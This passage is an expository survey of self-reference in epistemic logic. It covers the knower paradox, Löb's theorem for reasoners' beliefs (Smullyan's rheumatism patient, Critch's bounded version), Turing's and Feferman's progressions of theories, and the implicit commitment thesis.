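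Even with levels, she cannot know at any level that everything she knows, at whatever level, is true. If she could speak of knowing something at some level or other, she could form the sentence "I do not know this at any level", and the original proof would apply.

### Giving up closure

Stephen Maitzen argued in 1998 that the paradox refutes closure. Many philosophers already doubt closure when there are several premises. An author may have good reason to believe each statement in her book, but not that the whole book is free of errors, because small risks add up. Jerzak points out that this doubt doesn't help resolve the paradox, since the proof applies closure to a single known premise. Rejecting closure for a single premise means accepting that someone can know a statement, correctly deduce another from it by elementary steps, and still not know the result.

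Charles Cross replied to Maitzen in 2001 with a version of the paradox that does not assume closure. In this version, a statement is within a person's reach if it follows from something she knows. By definition, anything that follows from a statement within her reach is also within her reach. So if we replace "she knows" with "it is within her reach" throughout the proof, the contradiction returns. Cross therefore blamed known factivity, and Gabriel Uzquiano answered in 2004 that closure might be at fault after all.

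Cross's version does need a stronger form of known factivity, namely that the knower has it within her reach that everything within her reach is true. This assumption depends both on what "know" means and on logic and arithmetic never leading from truth to falsehood. But someone who wants to save the rest of our knowledge is unlikely to want to doubt elementary logic and arithmetic.

### Whether anyone knows that knowledge is factive

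Jerzak gives a reason to doubt known factivity when K applies to the codes of sentences. An instance of factivity then looks something like "if I know the sentence with code 587, then some number is 0". To know this, a person must know which sentence has that code, and she can't learn that by reflecting on the word "know". But an idealised mathematician can calculate which sentence has the code, so this reason for doubt applies only to real people.

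Even for them, it doesn't help in ordinary language. Jerzak's example is a starred sentence, "You don't know the first starred sentence on the page you're reading." The reader can see which sentence this is and understands every word of it. It is hard to deny that she also knows that the sentence is true if she knows it.

In *Montague's Paradox, Informal Provability, and Explicit Modal Logic*, Dean (2014) locates the problem in Montague's rule. He distinguishes "this is a proof of A" from "there exists a proof of A" and breaks the rule down into several principles about how the two are related. He argues that one of these principles is intuitively invalid, so we should not accept the rule without restriction. The distinction matters because the factivity premise in Montague's proof is about all possible proofs of N, including the one that uses this premise. A mathematician who checks a particular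 proof makes no such general assumption. According to de Vos and colleagues, Dean and Hidenori Kurokawa's work on the knower paradox also gives up the single knowledge predicate, as Anderson does, but replaces it with a very different number of predicates from Anderson's.

### Changing the logic

Jerzak keeps factivity, known factivity and closure, and rejects the step from line 3 to line 4. In classical logic, a statement that implies its own negation is false. In Jerzak's logic, which builds on work by Saul Kripke and Hartry Field, a sentence can have the value 1, 0 or ½, and its negation has 1 minus that value. N has the value ½, and so does "not N". K(N) implies its own negation, but we cannot conclude that K(N) is false, and it is indeterminate whether she knows N.

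Ordinary arithmetic is unaffected, because its sentences all have the value 1 or 0. But proof by contradiction is no longer generally valid for sentences about truth or knowledge. Deriving B from the assumption A also doesn't always allow one to conclude "if A, then B", so Jerzak needs a special conditional to state factivity. Closure covers only consequences in the weaker logic.

Jerzak's main argument for giving up classical logic is that the same change also deals with the Liar paradox. Anyone who keeps classical logic has to restrict the principles of truth and the principles of knowledge separately. Halbach and Horsten doubt that a single solution fits all these paradoxes and would try giving up particular principles first.

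Jerzak's consistency proof uses models in which the knower knows every mathematical truth. No machine could know all of them, so the proof does not show that a machine could have the same trust in itself. He considers the case for his logic unsettled in mathematics and stronger in everyday language.

### What a person can safely claim to know

The paradox can arise from a sentence about one person's knowledge, such as "Jill does not know this sentence". Jack can prove this sentence by the reasoning in lines 1 to 5 and know it without contradiction because, as with Ann's onlookers, it isn't about him. But if Jill follows the same reasoning, relying on her knowledge that whatever she knows is true, she reaches a contradiction.

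Jill can safely know that all the arithmetic she knows is true. Suppose that her axioms are those of PA together with "if I know S, then S" for every arithmetical sentence S, and that she knows exactly what follows from them. If the axioms of PA are true, all her axioms would be true even if "I know" applied to no sentence, so every arithmetical sentence that follows from them is true. The added axioms are therefore also true when "I know" has its real meaning, and so everything she knows is true. She also knows that she does not know 0 = 1. But by Gödel's second theorem, she does not know the arithmetical sentence stating that her axioms are consistent.

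She can also claim today that everything she knew yesterday was true, since yesterday's knowledge did not include today's claim. This is Anderson's step from one level to the next. Paradox becomes a danger when her claim covers everything she now knows, including what she knows about her own knowledge.

Most statements about her own knowledge are still harmless. If she knows that she knows that 7 is prime, she also knows the corresponding instance of factivity, because it follows. She might therefore try to claim that everything she knows is true, except for paradoxical sentences. But she cannot always recognise these by their wording. Jerzak's starred sentence is paradoxical only if it is the first starred sentence on the page. If "Paris is in France" appeared with a star further up the page, the same words would be an ordinary falsehood about what the reader knows.

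## When Löb's theorem applies to a person's beliefs

Thomason's believer trusts all her beliefs and ends up believing everything. A more cautious person might trust only some of them, such as her beliefs about her own family. Löb's theorem concerns trust in a single sentence, so it could cause trouble even for her. But Löb proved it for formal systems, and it applies to people only if their beliefs resemble the theorems of such a system in certain ways. The logician Raymond Smullyan set out the comparison in a conference paper, *Logicians Who Reason about Themselves* (1986), and in a book of puzzles, *Forever Undecided* (1987).

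### A belief that comes from nowhere

Smullyan replaces "the theory proves A" with "the reasoner believes A", which covers everything she believes now, has believed or will believe. The theorem then needs four conditions:

- Closure: she believes every truth of elementary logic, and if she believes A and "if A, then B", she believes B.
- Awareness: if she believes A, she believes that she believes A.
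- Belief in both: she believes that her beliefs are closed in this way and that she is aware of them.
- Self-reference: for the sentence S in question, there is a sentence L that she takes to be equivalent to "if I ever believe L, then S".

These are the derivability conditions with belief in place of provability, together with the sentence L that the diagonal lemma supplies in a formal system. A reasoner who meets them and believes "if I ever believe S, then S" will believe S.

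Smullyan's example is a patient with rheumatism who hopes that the mineral baths on a certain island will cure him. He believes that every islander either always tells the truth or always lies. His doctor, whom he trusts, has told him that the cure is largely psychological, and that if he ever believes it will work, it will. He has no evidence that it will work and doesn't know whether he will ever believe that it will. Then an islander tells him that if he ever believes the islander to be truthful, the cure will work. The patient reasons:

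1. This man is truthful if and only if what he told me is so.
2. Suppose I come to believe that he is truthful. Then I will believe what he told me.
3. I will also be aware that I believe he is truthful.
4. From these two beliefs I will conclude that the cure will work.
5. According to my doctor, if I believe that the cure will work, it will. So if I ever believe that this man is truthful, the cure will work.
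6. That is exactly what he told me, so he is truthful.
7. I now believe that he is truthful. By line 5, the cure will work.

This argument provides no evidence about the baths. The islander may be a liar, and the island may not have the rule about truth-tellers and liars, since the patient only has to believe that it does. The patient's new belief is true if the doctor was right, but otherwise he has no grounds for it. Had the doctor said that the patient would live to 200 if he believed that he would, a similar remark from an islander would have convinced him of that too.

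Someone who trusts all her own beliefs accepts a conditional like the doctor's, "if I believe S, then S", for every sentence S. Smullyan calls such a reasoner conceited. A modest reasoner believes the conditional only when she believes S. Löb's theorem implies that anyone who meets the four conditions is modest, though she may be modest only because she believes everything.

### Whether people meet the conditions

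*Forever Undecided* notes that closure would require something like immortality, and real people do not satisfy it. But the patient needs only the few consequences in his seven lines, which most readers can follow. Line 4 is the easiest to doubt because it predicts what he will conclude, and a man who knows he often overlooks things may not be sure of that prediction. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, similarly notes that a reasoner may satisfy closure and awareness without knowing it. Still, the patient has just thought of the inference, so he is unlikely to miss it. If he does miss it, he avoids the unsupported belief because he is a poor reasoner, which gives him no reason to trust his other beliefs.

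People are also not aware of everything they believe. Ahrenbach (2024) builds on this in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. He points out that KD45, the standard logic of rational belief, includes closure, awareness and the principle that one never believes a contradiction, and that it becomes inconsistent once the believer can use sentences like L. His own system drops awareness and requires only that an agent who believes A find it reasonable to think that she knows A. Löb's theorem then no longer follows for belief. But knowledge in his system is still factive and still obeys Montague's rule, so allowing the self-referential sentences he wants brings back the knower paradox.

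Dropping the assumption of awareness does not make complete self-trust safe for belief either, because Thomason's argument needs awareness only for its last step. Without awareness, his believer still believes the sentence M, which in effect states that she does not believe it, and she also believes that she doesn't believe M. *Forever Undecided* calls this condition peculiar. If she is unaware of believing M, her beliefs need not contradict each other, but her belief that she doesn't believe M is false.

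Awareness also depends on memory. Smullyan describes an immortal reasoner who remembers what he did and did not believe on every past day. If he believes A on the tenth day, he will later believe that he believed A on the tenth day, and therefore that he believes A at some time. People forget such things, and if the patient forgot after line 6 that he had decided the islander was truthful, he would not reach line 7. But the argument takes about a minute, so forgetting is unlikely to stop him.

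Smullyan's picture fits changes of mind less well. Suppose a woman believes on Monday that the chemist's was open the day before, and learns on Tuesday that it was closed. Because her beliefs in the model include all those she ever holds, she counts as inconsistent, and by closure she believes everything. This is plainly an artifact of the model. A real patient could also change his mind about the islander or the doctor when he noticed how little evidence he had for the cure. Smullyan says that he and his readers would probably doubt the rules of the island if believing them led to a contradiction. That would be sensible, but it means giving up a premise, and the premise that should go may be the person's trust in herself.

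People also do not infer everything from a contradiction, as the debate over Lucas brought out, and this limits the harm that too much self-trust can do. But it doesn't justify the trust, because anyone with contradictory beliefs has at least one false belief, and so is wrong to think that everything she believes is true.

Finally, nobody has a fixed list of axioms from which all her beliefs follow. This alone does not rule out Löb's theorem, because the four conditions do not mention axioms, and Gödel's proof applied even to McCullough's theory, whose theorems no program can list. But it does affect self-reference. If a formula of arithmetic defines a reasoner's beliefs, the diagonal lemma gives her L automatically. Without such a formula, she has to get L from somewhere else, such as an islander or ordinary English: "If I ever believe this sentence, the cure will work." Ahrenbach argues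 that people plainly can reason about such sentences, so a model of human belief has to include them. But a person can understand the sentence without accepting that it is true exactly when what it states is so. Smullyan advises visitors to refuse to believe the rules of the island, and he notes that mathematical systems cannot do this.

### Static and dynamic belief

Smullyan's reasoner has one completed set of beliefs. Perlis was interested in what happens when beliefs about one's own beliefs change the set. If someone has exactly two beliefs and comes to believe that she has exactly two, she now has three, so the new belief is false. A belief that she has at least two would stay true.

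Perlis distinguishes static from dynamic theories of belief. In a static theory, a small addition to the agent's beliefs can force her to change her general principles about them. The main example is an agent for whom "I believe A" means that A is provable from a particular list of axioms by particular rules. If she learns something that does not follow from those axioms, the definition then describes what she used to believe. In a dynamic theory, the agent refers to her beliefs without specifying how she arrives at them, and her general principles survive when she learns something new.

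Perlis suggests that people might well believe, for example, "if I believe that I have an elder brother, then I have one". A woman could have good grounds for this, since people are rarely wrong about such things, and yet not believe that she has an elder brother. If she met Smullyan's conditions, she would believe, by Löb's theorem, that she has one, even if she knew she was an only child. People seem able to accept the conditional without coming to believe in a brother they don't have, so it is doubtful that the theorem describes them, although few have tried to reason as the patient did.

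Perlis proves that one can consistently add any number of conditionals of the form "if she believes A, then A" to a consistent theory, as long as A does not mention belief. The proof starts from a situation in which the original theory is true and interprets "she believes A" as "A is true in that situation", so every such conditional holds automatically. Trusting one's beliefs in this way therefore need not lead to a contradiction. But the proof gives no reason to think that any actual person's beliefs are true, because it assumes that she believes exactly the truths.

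One drawback is that the agent is guaranteed to be aware of the beliefs that come from the original theory, but not of her new beliefs about believing. Perlis wanted a theory in which she believes A exactly when she believes that she believes A, and which still contains many conditionals like the one about the brother. He left open how many such a theory could contain.

### Reasoners with limited time

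The patient's reasoning concerns what he will ever believe, and ordinary provability allows proofs of any length. People and computers have to stop somewhere, and limiting the length of proofs partly avoids Löb's theorem, at least for a single sentence S and a fixed limit. A theory like PA can always prove "if S has a proof of at most a million characters, then S", because the proof can in principle check every string up to that length. If one of them is a proof of S, then PA can prove S, and if none is, the "if" part is false. But a proof that checks them all would be far longer than a million characters.

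A practical reasoner would want one manageable proof that covers searches of every length. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows that Löb's theorem returns in this case. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that sets a limit on the length of proofs. Suppose that a theory proves:

For every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k).

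Then there is some threshold such that the theory proves p(k) for every k above it.

The theorem requires that proofs in the theory can use abbreviations and can express the number k in roughly log k symbols, as binary notation does. It also requires the limit f(k) to grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c, where E(n) is the number of characters the theory may need to prove that a certain sentence has a proof of n characters. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n for well-designed theorem provers, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

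This requirement is mild because a proof about a long search doesn't have to carry out the search. A proof about what a search of a million characters would find has to include the number one million, which takes 20 binary digits. Making the search ten times as long adds only three or four digits. So once k is large enough, the proof that Löb's argument produces is short enough for the search to find.

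Critch applies this to two copies of a program that play a game once, each of which either cooperates or defects. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each copy can read the other's code, and it cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the other will cooperate with it. It looks as though each copy's proof would depend on the other's, so neither would find one within k characters and both would defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and at first all of them gave either the wrong answer or a bad argument for the right one.

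The copies cooperate if k is large enough. Let p(k) be the statement that they cooperate. The program is written so that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k characters, and the theory can prove this for every k. By the bounded theorem, the theory therefore proves p(k) for all large k. The program's code has the same role as the doctor's remark, and the copies find a proof of their own cooperation much as the patient came to believe in his cure.

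So limited resources alone do not protect a reasoner that searches for proofs in a fixed system. People rarely search this way, and the theorem does not specify the size of the threshold. But a person who hopes to escape Löb's theorem has to point to something other than her limited lifespan that distinguishes her from a formal system.

### What the idealised mathematician can believe

Suppose the idealised mathematician meets all four of Smullyan's conditions. If she believes that everything she believes is true, she believes "if I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem she believes that 0 = 1. The same happens if she believes only that she is consistent, because that belief amounts to the same conditional.

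Even her doubts can be self-fulfilling. Suppose she believes "if I ever believe that I am consistent, I will be inconsistent". *Forever Undecided* shows that she is right. If she came to believe that she was consistent, she would know that she believed it, and would conclude that she was inconsistent. She would then believe both that she was consistent and that she was not.

She cannot safely believe that she is inconsistent either. Suppose that she is consistent, and that whenever she believes that she believes something, she does believe it. If she believed that she was inconsistent, she would believe that she believed 0 = 1. She would then believe 0 = 1, and so be inconsistent. Smullyan concludes that such a reasoner can never decide whether she is consistent. Likewise, if PA is sound, it proves neither Con(PA) nor its negation. Other people can still correctly believe that the reasoner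 is consistent.

This argument concerns outright belief, so it doesn't cover a mathematician who is merely very confident of her soundness. It also depends on a self-referential sentence like L. The mathematician of epistemic arithmetic can safely know that whatever she knows is true because she has no such sentence about her own knowledge. If she learnt which program she was, she could use the diagonal lemma to construct one. She could then prove the equivalence, so she could not take Smullyan's advice and refuse to believe it.

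## How far a reasoner can extend a theory by affirming its soundness

A reasoner who meets Smullyan's conditions cannot safely believe that her beliefs as a whole are consistent, but she can still affirm the consistency of a theory she already uses. If she starts with PA, she can add Con(PA) as an axiom. The enlarged theory does not prove its own consistency, so she can add that as well, and so on. Suppose she is willing to take all these steps, leaving aside whether accepting a theory obliges her to. In 1939 Alan Turing investigated how much arithmetic she could then prove.

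### Past every finite stage

Let T(0) be PA, and let each T(n + 1) be T(n) plus the statement that T(n) is consistent. If the axioms of PA are true, all these theories are sound. Let T(ω) be the theory that combines all their axioms. It is also consistent, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms and would therefore already exist in some T(n). But a program can list the axioms of T(ω), so by Gödel's second theorem T(ω) does not prove its own consistency. Adding the statement that T(ω) is consistent gives T(ω + 1), and the process can be repeated from there.

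The labels ω and ω + 1 are ordinals, which number the positions in a line that may continue past infinitely many places. The line must be well-ordered, meaning that nobody could keep stepping back to earlier positions forever. The negative whole numbers in their usual order are not well-ordered, because one can step back from −1 to −2, −3 and so on without end. If the whole numbers are arranged as 1, 2, 3 and so on, with 0 after all the others, then 1 is at position 0, 2 is at position 1, and 0 is at position ω. If all the even numbers come first and all the odd numbers follow, the line has length ω + ω. Infinitely many lines of length ω, one after another, have length ω². Much later come ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω).

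To express the consistency of T(ω) in arithmetic, one needs a program that lists its axioms, and so a program that lists the earlier stages. The logician Stephen Kleene devised a system of names for ordinals that contains this information. Each name, or notation, is a whole number, so PA can refer to it. *Truth and Turing* gives the rules, which are roughly these:

- 0 is a notation for the ordinal 0.
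- If a is a notation for an ordinal, suc(a) is a notation for the next one.
- If program e outputs a notation for every input 0, 1, 2 and so on, each further along the same line than the last, then lim(e) is a notation for the first ordinal after all of them.

One ordinal can have many notations. A program that outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a notation for ω, and so does one that outputs only those for 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The corresponding theories have the same theorems, but the sentences expressing their consistency mention different programs, and PA may be unable to prove those sentences equivalent.

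### Turing's theorem

Turing's theorem concerns sentences of the form "every number has property P", where a program can check whether a given number has P. For every true sentence of this form, there is a notation a for ω + 1 such that T(a) proves the sentence, and a program can find the notation from the sentence. *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) began with a stronger theory than PA and added a form of local reflection instead of consistency, but Turing's proof also works for the sequence above.

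His own example was Fermat's last theorem, which nobody had proved in 1939. It states that no number codes a counterexample to Fermat's claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing’s and Feferman’s Results on Recursive Progressions* describes the trick. Let e be a program that, given n, checks the numbers from 0 to n. It outputs the ordinary notation for n if none of them codes a counterexample, and suc(lim(e)) if one does. Kleene's recursion theorem allows e to refer to itself.

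Write d for lim(e). If Fermat's last theorem is true, e outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on, so d is a notation for ω and suc(d) is a notation for ω + 1. PA can also carry out the following argument:

1. Suppose that there is a counterexample.
2. Then from some point on, e always outputs suc(d), so T(d) contains all the axioms of T(suc(d)).
3. One of these axioms states that T(d) is consistent. T(d) therefore proves its own consistency, and is inconsistent.
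4. So if T(d) is consistent, there is no counterexample.

T(suc(d)) has the consistency of T(d) as an axiom, so it proves Fermat's last theorem.

The construction in these four lines works whether or not the theorem is true. For example, it also works for the false sentence "every number is less than 1,000". The program then outputs the notations for 0 to 999, and after that only suc(d). T(suc(d)) proves that every number is less than 1,000, but only because it is inconsistent. Here suc(d) is not a notation for any ordinal, since d would have to come after suc(d). To rely on the proof of Fermat's last theorem, a reasoner must first know that suc(d) is a notation for an ordinal, which is the case exactly when the theorem is true. Turing called his completeness theorem "of no value" for this reason.

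The long series of consistency statements has almost nothing to do with the result. Suppose a sentence is on a list of axioms if it is an axiom of PA, or if it is "0 = 1" and Fermat's last theorem has a counterexample. If the theorem is true, the list contains exactly the axioms of PA. But the statement that the list, described this way, is consistent implies the theorem, so adding that one statement is enough to prove it. Franzen (2003), in *Progressions of theories*, concludes that the sequence goes on to ω + 1 only because a limit stage is the first place where Kleene's notations allow such a strange description. Zach (2003) objected in the same discussion that the earlier axioms do play a role, because the proof uses the consistency of the theory that contains them. That is true of Turing's proof, but the one-step version works without them.

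### Feferman's theorem

Turing's sequence does not prove every true sentence of the form "for every number m there is a number n such that …", where a program can check the last part, though he expected it to. Local reflection adds axioms of the form □S → S, where the box refers to provability at the stage before. If the earlier stage proves S, the axiom adds nothing. If it doesn't, "not □S" is a true sentence of the simpler form in Turing's theorem, and the axiom follows from it by logic. So everything the sequence proves follows from PA and true sentences of that simpler form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that some true sentences of the more complicated form do not follow from these.

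In 1962 Feferman replaced local reflection with uniform reflection, which covers formulas with number variables. He proved that every true sentence of arithmetic is then provable at some stage indexed by an ordinal below ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

His proof is notoriously difficult. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) give a much shorter one in *Feferman's completeness theorem*. For any arithmetical sentence φ, they construct a program that arranges certain whole numbers in an order L, and L is a well-order exactly when φ is true. The numbers code finite attempts to show that φ is false, and each attempt comes after its continuations in L. If φ is false, some attempt can continue for ever, and its continuations form an endless series of steps backwards in L.

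PA can then prove φ using induction along L, the principle that if a property holds at a position whenever it holds at all earlier positions, then it holds at every position. We still need to show that repeated uniform reflection proves this principle. Suppose that one stage proves, separately for each position before b, that induction works up to that position. By uniform reflection, the next stage can combine these infinitely many results into one and conclude that induction works up to b.

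Showing that this happens at every position seems to require induction along L, which the argument is supposed to establish. Pakhomov and colleagues avoid this circularity by showing in PA that if the claim about all the stages is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves the claim.

As in Turing's case, the construction also works when φ is false. L is then not well-ordered, and the final theory proves a falsehood. The proof of φ is therefore only as trustworthy as one's reasons for thinking that L is well-ordered, which by construction is equivalent to φ.

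Pakhomov and colleagues also improve Feferman's bound. With Kleene's notations, ω + 1 is enough for Turing's sentences, and ω² + 1 is enough for sentences of the form "for every number there is a number such that for every number …". Each further pair of alternating quantifiers raises the exponent by one, so ordinals below ω^ω are enough for all of arithmetic, and no smaller bound is enough.

Every truth of arithmetic becomes provable before stage ω^ω if the ordinal notation is strange enough. This bound has been described as a negative result, because it means we can't measure how deep a truth is by the number of times one has to affirm soundness before proving it. With only the ordinary notations for these ordinals, all the stages below ω^ω together form a single formal system. This system has an unprovable Gödel sentence like any other, so the additional power comes from the choice of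 notation.

### Recognising a notation

The philosopher Stewart Shapiro observed that someone who could always tell which numbers are notations could determine the truth of every arithmetical sentence. She would use uniform reflection to generate the theorems of T(a) for every notation a until she found the sentence or its negation. But Franzen points out that one doesn't need Feferman's theorem to see how powerful she would be, since logicians already knew that identifying the notations is harder than deciding arithmetic. Even a program with access to a complete list of arithmetical truths could not always identify the notations.

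She might instead avoid choosing among notations by following one fixed path through them. Feferman proved that some paths lead to every arithmetical truth. However, *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that no such path can be defined even by a formula of the form "there is a set of numbers such that …", with only arithmetic after the opening phrase. Such formulas can define far more than a program can compute, so nobody could be given instructions for following the path. Franzen adds that along other paths the sequence never becomes complete.

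Turing divided mathematical reasoning into intuition, which produces spontaneous judgements, and ingenuity, which arranges the steps of a proof so that the judgements are easy to make. Since Gödel had shown that no formal system could do without intuition altogether, Turing wanted to confine it to the step of recognising that a formula represents an ordinal. A machine could do the rest. He also wanted this step to require as little intuition as possible. The notation for Fermat's last theorem requires too much, because recognising that it represents an ordinal takes as much insight as seeing that the theorem is true.

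Many notations are much easier to recognise as genuine. Anyone can see that the usual notation for ω is genuine, so someone who trusts PA can accept T(ω + 1) with the ordinary description of its axioms. She then learns things that PA cannot prove.

### Stages that one has proved safe

The rules of an autonomous sequence require this recognition. A reasoner may go on to the stage with notation a only after an earlier stage has proved that the ordinals up to a are well-ordered. In the language of arithmetic, this means proving induction along those ordinals for every property the language can express. The notation for Fermat's last theorem is therefore unavailable until an earlier stage has proved the theorem.

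PA proves induction along the usual notation for every ordinal below ε₀ (epsilon-zero), the first ordinal after ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. It does not prove induction along ε₀ itself, the principle that Gentzen added in his consistency proof. A reasoner who starts from PA can therefore reach every stage below ε₀, but if she adds only consistency statements, she gets no further, because none of these stages proves induction along ε₀.

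Uniform reflection takes her past ε₀. PA proves induction up to each of the ordinals ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, and it also proves that every one of these cases is provable in PA. One use of uniform reflection then gives induction up to ε₀. According to Halbach, who tentatively credits the result to Feferman, the autonomous sequence based on uniform reflection eventually proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA with truth predicates for every finite level, where each predicate applies to sentences containing the earlier ones.

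If she may also add a new truth predicate at each stage, including infinite stages, she can reach every ordinal below a much larger one called Γ₀ (gamma-zero). *Proof Theory* reports that Kurt Schütte and Feferman independently identified this limit in 1963. They were studying theories that introduce sets in levels, each referring only to sets from earlier levels. Γ₀ is the first ordinal for which no earlier level can justify induction. Halbach says that beyond this point "we don't have suitable well-orderings".

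Even in an autonomous sequence, the number of a stage is a poor measure of its strength. Franzen notes that, for any stage below ε₀ in the ordinary sequence of consistency statements, a reasoner can prove that stage consistent at some autonomous notation for ω + 1. Roughly, once she has proved the consistency statement by the long route, she can also prove that Turing's notation for it is genuine, and may then use the short route. For Franzen, autonomous stages matter because we can argue that their theorems belong to our implicit or potential mathematical knowledge.

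### Lucas's contest beyond the finite stages

Lucas said that continuing through the infinite ordinals only repeats the pattern of his contest with the mechanist. Notations make it possible to say what each side has to do. The mechanist chooses a notation a and names a machine that prints the theorems of T(a), which already includes the consistency statements for all the earlier stages. Lucas replies that T(a) is consistent, which, if true, the machine cannot prove. The mechanist then names the machine for T(suc(a)), and so on. Both of them can write down the next consistency statement mechanically.

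If PA is sound and a is a genuine notation, T(a) is sound and Lucas's reply is true. But the mechanist might choose a number that only looks like a notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a program e whose first output is suc(lim(e)). The theory T(lim(e)) then contains the statement of its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and Lucas's reply is false. To answer Putnam's question of how he knows that the machine is consistent, Lucas must now explain how he knows that a is a notation.

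Suppose that Lucas recognises notations by some method that a program could follow. Then one program can list all the notations he would ever accept and print the theorems of all the corresponding theories. If all those notations are genuine, there is a notation for a still larger ordinal, but by assumption Lucas would not recognise it. If instead no program can list the notations he would recognise, he has an ability that no machine has, but that is what he set out to prove, and Gödel's theorem gives no reason to believe it. Zach thought it useful to make the idea of repeatedly adding Gödel sentences precise because one can then see that it gives Lucas no philosophical advantage.

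The autonomous sequence does not help Lucas either. A program can search each stage for proofs that further notations are well-ordered, and move on whenever it finds one. It can print everything a person could prove by following the same rules, up to Γ₀. The person can go further if she knows that every autonomous stage is sound, because it follows that Γ₀ is well-ordered. But she has not learnt that every stage is sound from any of the stages, and if she can state it as an axiom, the mechanist can add it to the program.

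## Whether accepting a theory commits one to its soundness

A reasoner who starts from PA can add its consistency as a new axiom, and many logicians think she has little choice. It would be odd to use PA's axioms every day while saying that, for all one knows, they prove 0 = 1. The philosopher Walter Dean named the idea behind this reaction the implicit commitment thesis, though he also criticised it. In his version, anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory is thereby committed to further statements in its language that the theory cannot prove. If this is right, a mathematician could trust a theory as a whole without first proving it sound, and Gödel's second theorem would not prevent her from doing so.

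Philosophers disagree about what the thesis means. In a 2026 article, Maciej Głowacki and Matteo Zicchetti give consistency as their example of a commitment, while Halbach considers a version that covers full soundness and repeats the step through the infinite ordinals. In *Reflecting on believability* (2024), Głowacki and Łełyk point out that "committed" is ambiguous too. For Dean, a person who accepts the theory is obliged to accept the further statements, whereas for Horsten she is only entitled to accept them or justified in accepting them.

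By "accepting" a theory, Halbach means using it and being willing to call its theorems true without qualification. Mathematicians don't accept the axioms of group theory in this sense, because those axioms describe many different structures rather than one in particular. One can also accept a theory merely as a useful instrument. *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance*, by Luca Castaldo and Głowacki, treats this as a weaker attitude whose commitments need a separate study.

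The thesis can't safely apply to every theory, because some consistent theories, such as PA plus the negation of Con(PA), contradict the statement that they are consistent. Halbach refuses to restrict the thesis to sound theories, because a person must be able to tell whether a theory meets the restriction. Under this restriction, she would need to know that a theory was sound before she could find out that she was committed to its soundness.

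### The argument from truth

The most familiar defence of the thesis is a proof that the theory is sound. For PA, it goes as follows:

1. Every axiom of PA is true.
2. The rules of inference never lead from truths to a falsehood. For example, if A and "if A, then B" are both true, then B is true.
3. The first line of any proof is an axiom, so it is true.
4. If the first n lines of a proof are true, so is the next line, because it is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule.
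5. By induction, every line of every proof is true, and so every theorem of PA is true.
6. Since 0 = 1 is not true, PA does not prove it. So PA is consistent.

PA cannot define truth for its own sentences, so one has to add the word "true", with axioms that specify how the truth of a sentence depends on its parts. For example, "not A" is true exactly when A is not true, and "for every n, φ(n)" is true exactly when φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all true.

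These axioms are still not enough. Line 5 uses induction on the property "every line of every proof with n lines is true". Since this property involves truth, none of PA's own induction axioms covers it. Line 1 also needs induction about truth, because PA has infinitely many induction axioms and the argument must show that all of them are true. Take any formula φ such that φ(0) is true, and φ(n + 1) is true whenever φ(n) is. Concluding that φ(n) is true for every n requires induction on the property "φ(n) is true".

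Nicolai and Piazza (2019), in *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, cite a theorem by Graham Leigh. If we add to PA the axioms for truth and the statement that all the axioms of PA are true, but don't allow the word "true" in induction axioms, the enlarged theory proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA. So someone who grants line 1 still can't reach line 6 without induction about truth.

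There is a good case for allowing induction on statements that use a truth predicate. The philosopher Hartry Field argued that this induction depends on the fact that each whole number has only finitely many predecessors, not on anything special about truth. Feferman's open-ended schema of induction already covers such statements, but someone who accepts that schema has accepted more than the listed axioms of PA.

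Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, doubts that the argument supports the implicit commitment thesis. Once we add a suitable theory of truth to PA, the soundness of PA is an ordinary theorem, so it is an explicit consequence of the two theories together. The argument then depends on what justifies the theory of truth. Philosophers disagree about this, and the argument fails on some popular accounts of truth.

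### Certainty and entitlement

Brauer's own argument uses certainty instead of truth. A person is mathematically certain of a statement if she has no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Worries about whether numbers exist are philosophical, so they do not make 1 + 1 = 2 uncertain in this sense. A test that shows a number is prime with very high probability still leaves mathematical grounds for doubting that it is prime. Brauer thinks at least the axioms of PA without induction are mathematically certain.

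A woman who is certain of a theory's axioms can also be certain of the statement "if the axioms prove S, then S". If she were not, there would be a mathematically plausible situation in which the axioms prove S but S fails. One of the axioms would also fail in that situation, because S follows from them. But since she is certain of the axioms, they hold in every plausible situation. This argument works for every sentence S, which gives her local reflection for the theory. She need not go through the argument herself, because it concerns her grounds for doubt and not what she has thought about.

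Brauer says the argument can do without situations, in reply to the suspicion that "holding" or "failing" in a situation is just being true or false under another name. The argument needs only two premises: that certainty carries over from premises to conclusions, and that it is certain that if the axioms hold and prove S, then S.

The second premise is stronger than it looks. For a theory with finitely many axioms, it amounts to local reflection for pure logic. Nicolai and Piazza consider a very weak arithmetic acceptable to Edward Nelson, a mathematician who doubted that 2ⁿ exists for every number n. They show that adding uniform reflection for pure logic to this theory gives all the induction axioms of PA, and so commits Nelson to what he doubted. This result does not refute Brauer's argument, which claims only local reflection, but it shows that someone may accept every rule of logic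 and still have reasons not to accept a general statement that logic is reliable.

Certainty in Brauer's sense is also hard to recognise. If a theory is inconsistent, it proves 0 = 1, which everyone has grounds to doubt. By Brauer's principle, these are also grounds to doubt the axioms, even if nobody has noticed that they lead to 0 = 1. Frege's axioms were inconsistent, so he was never certain of them, however sure he felt. To know whether she is certain of PA in this sense, a mathematician has to rule out that it is inconsistent, so she cannot learn from the argument that it is consistent.

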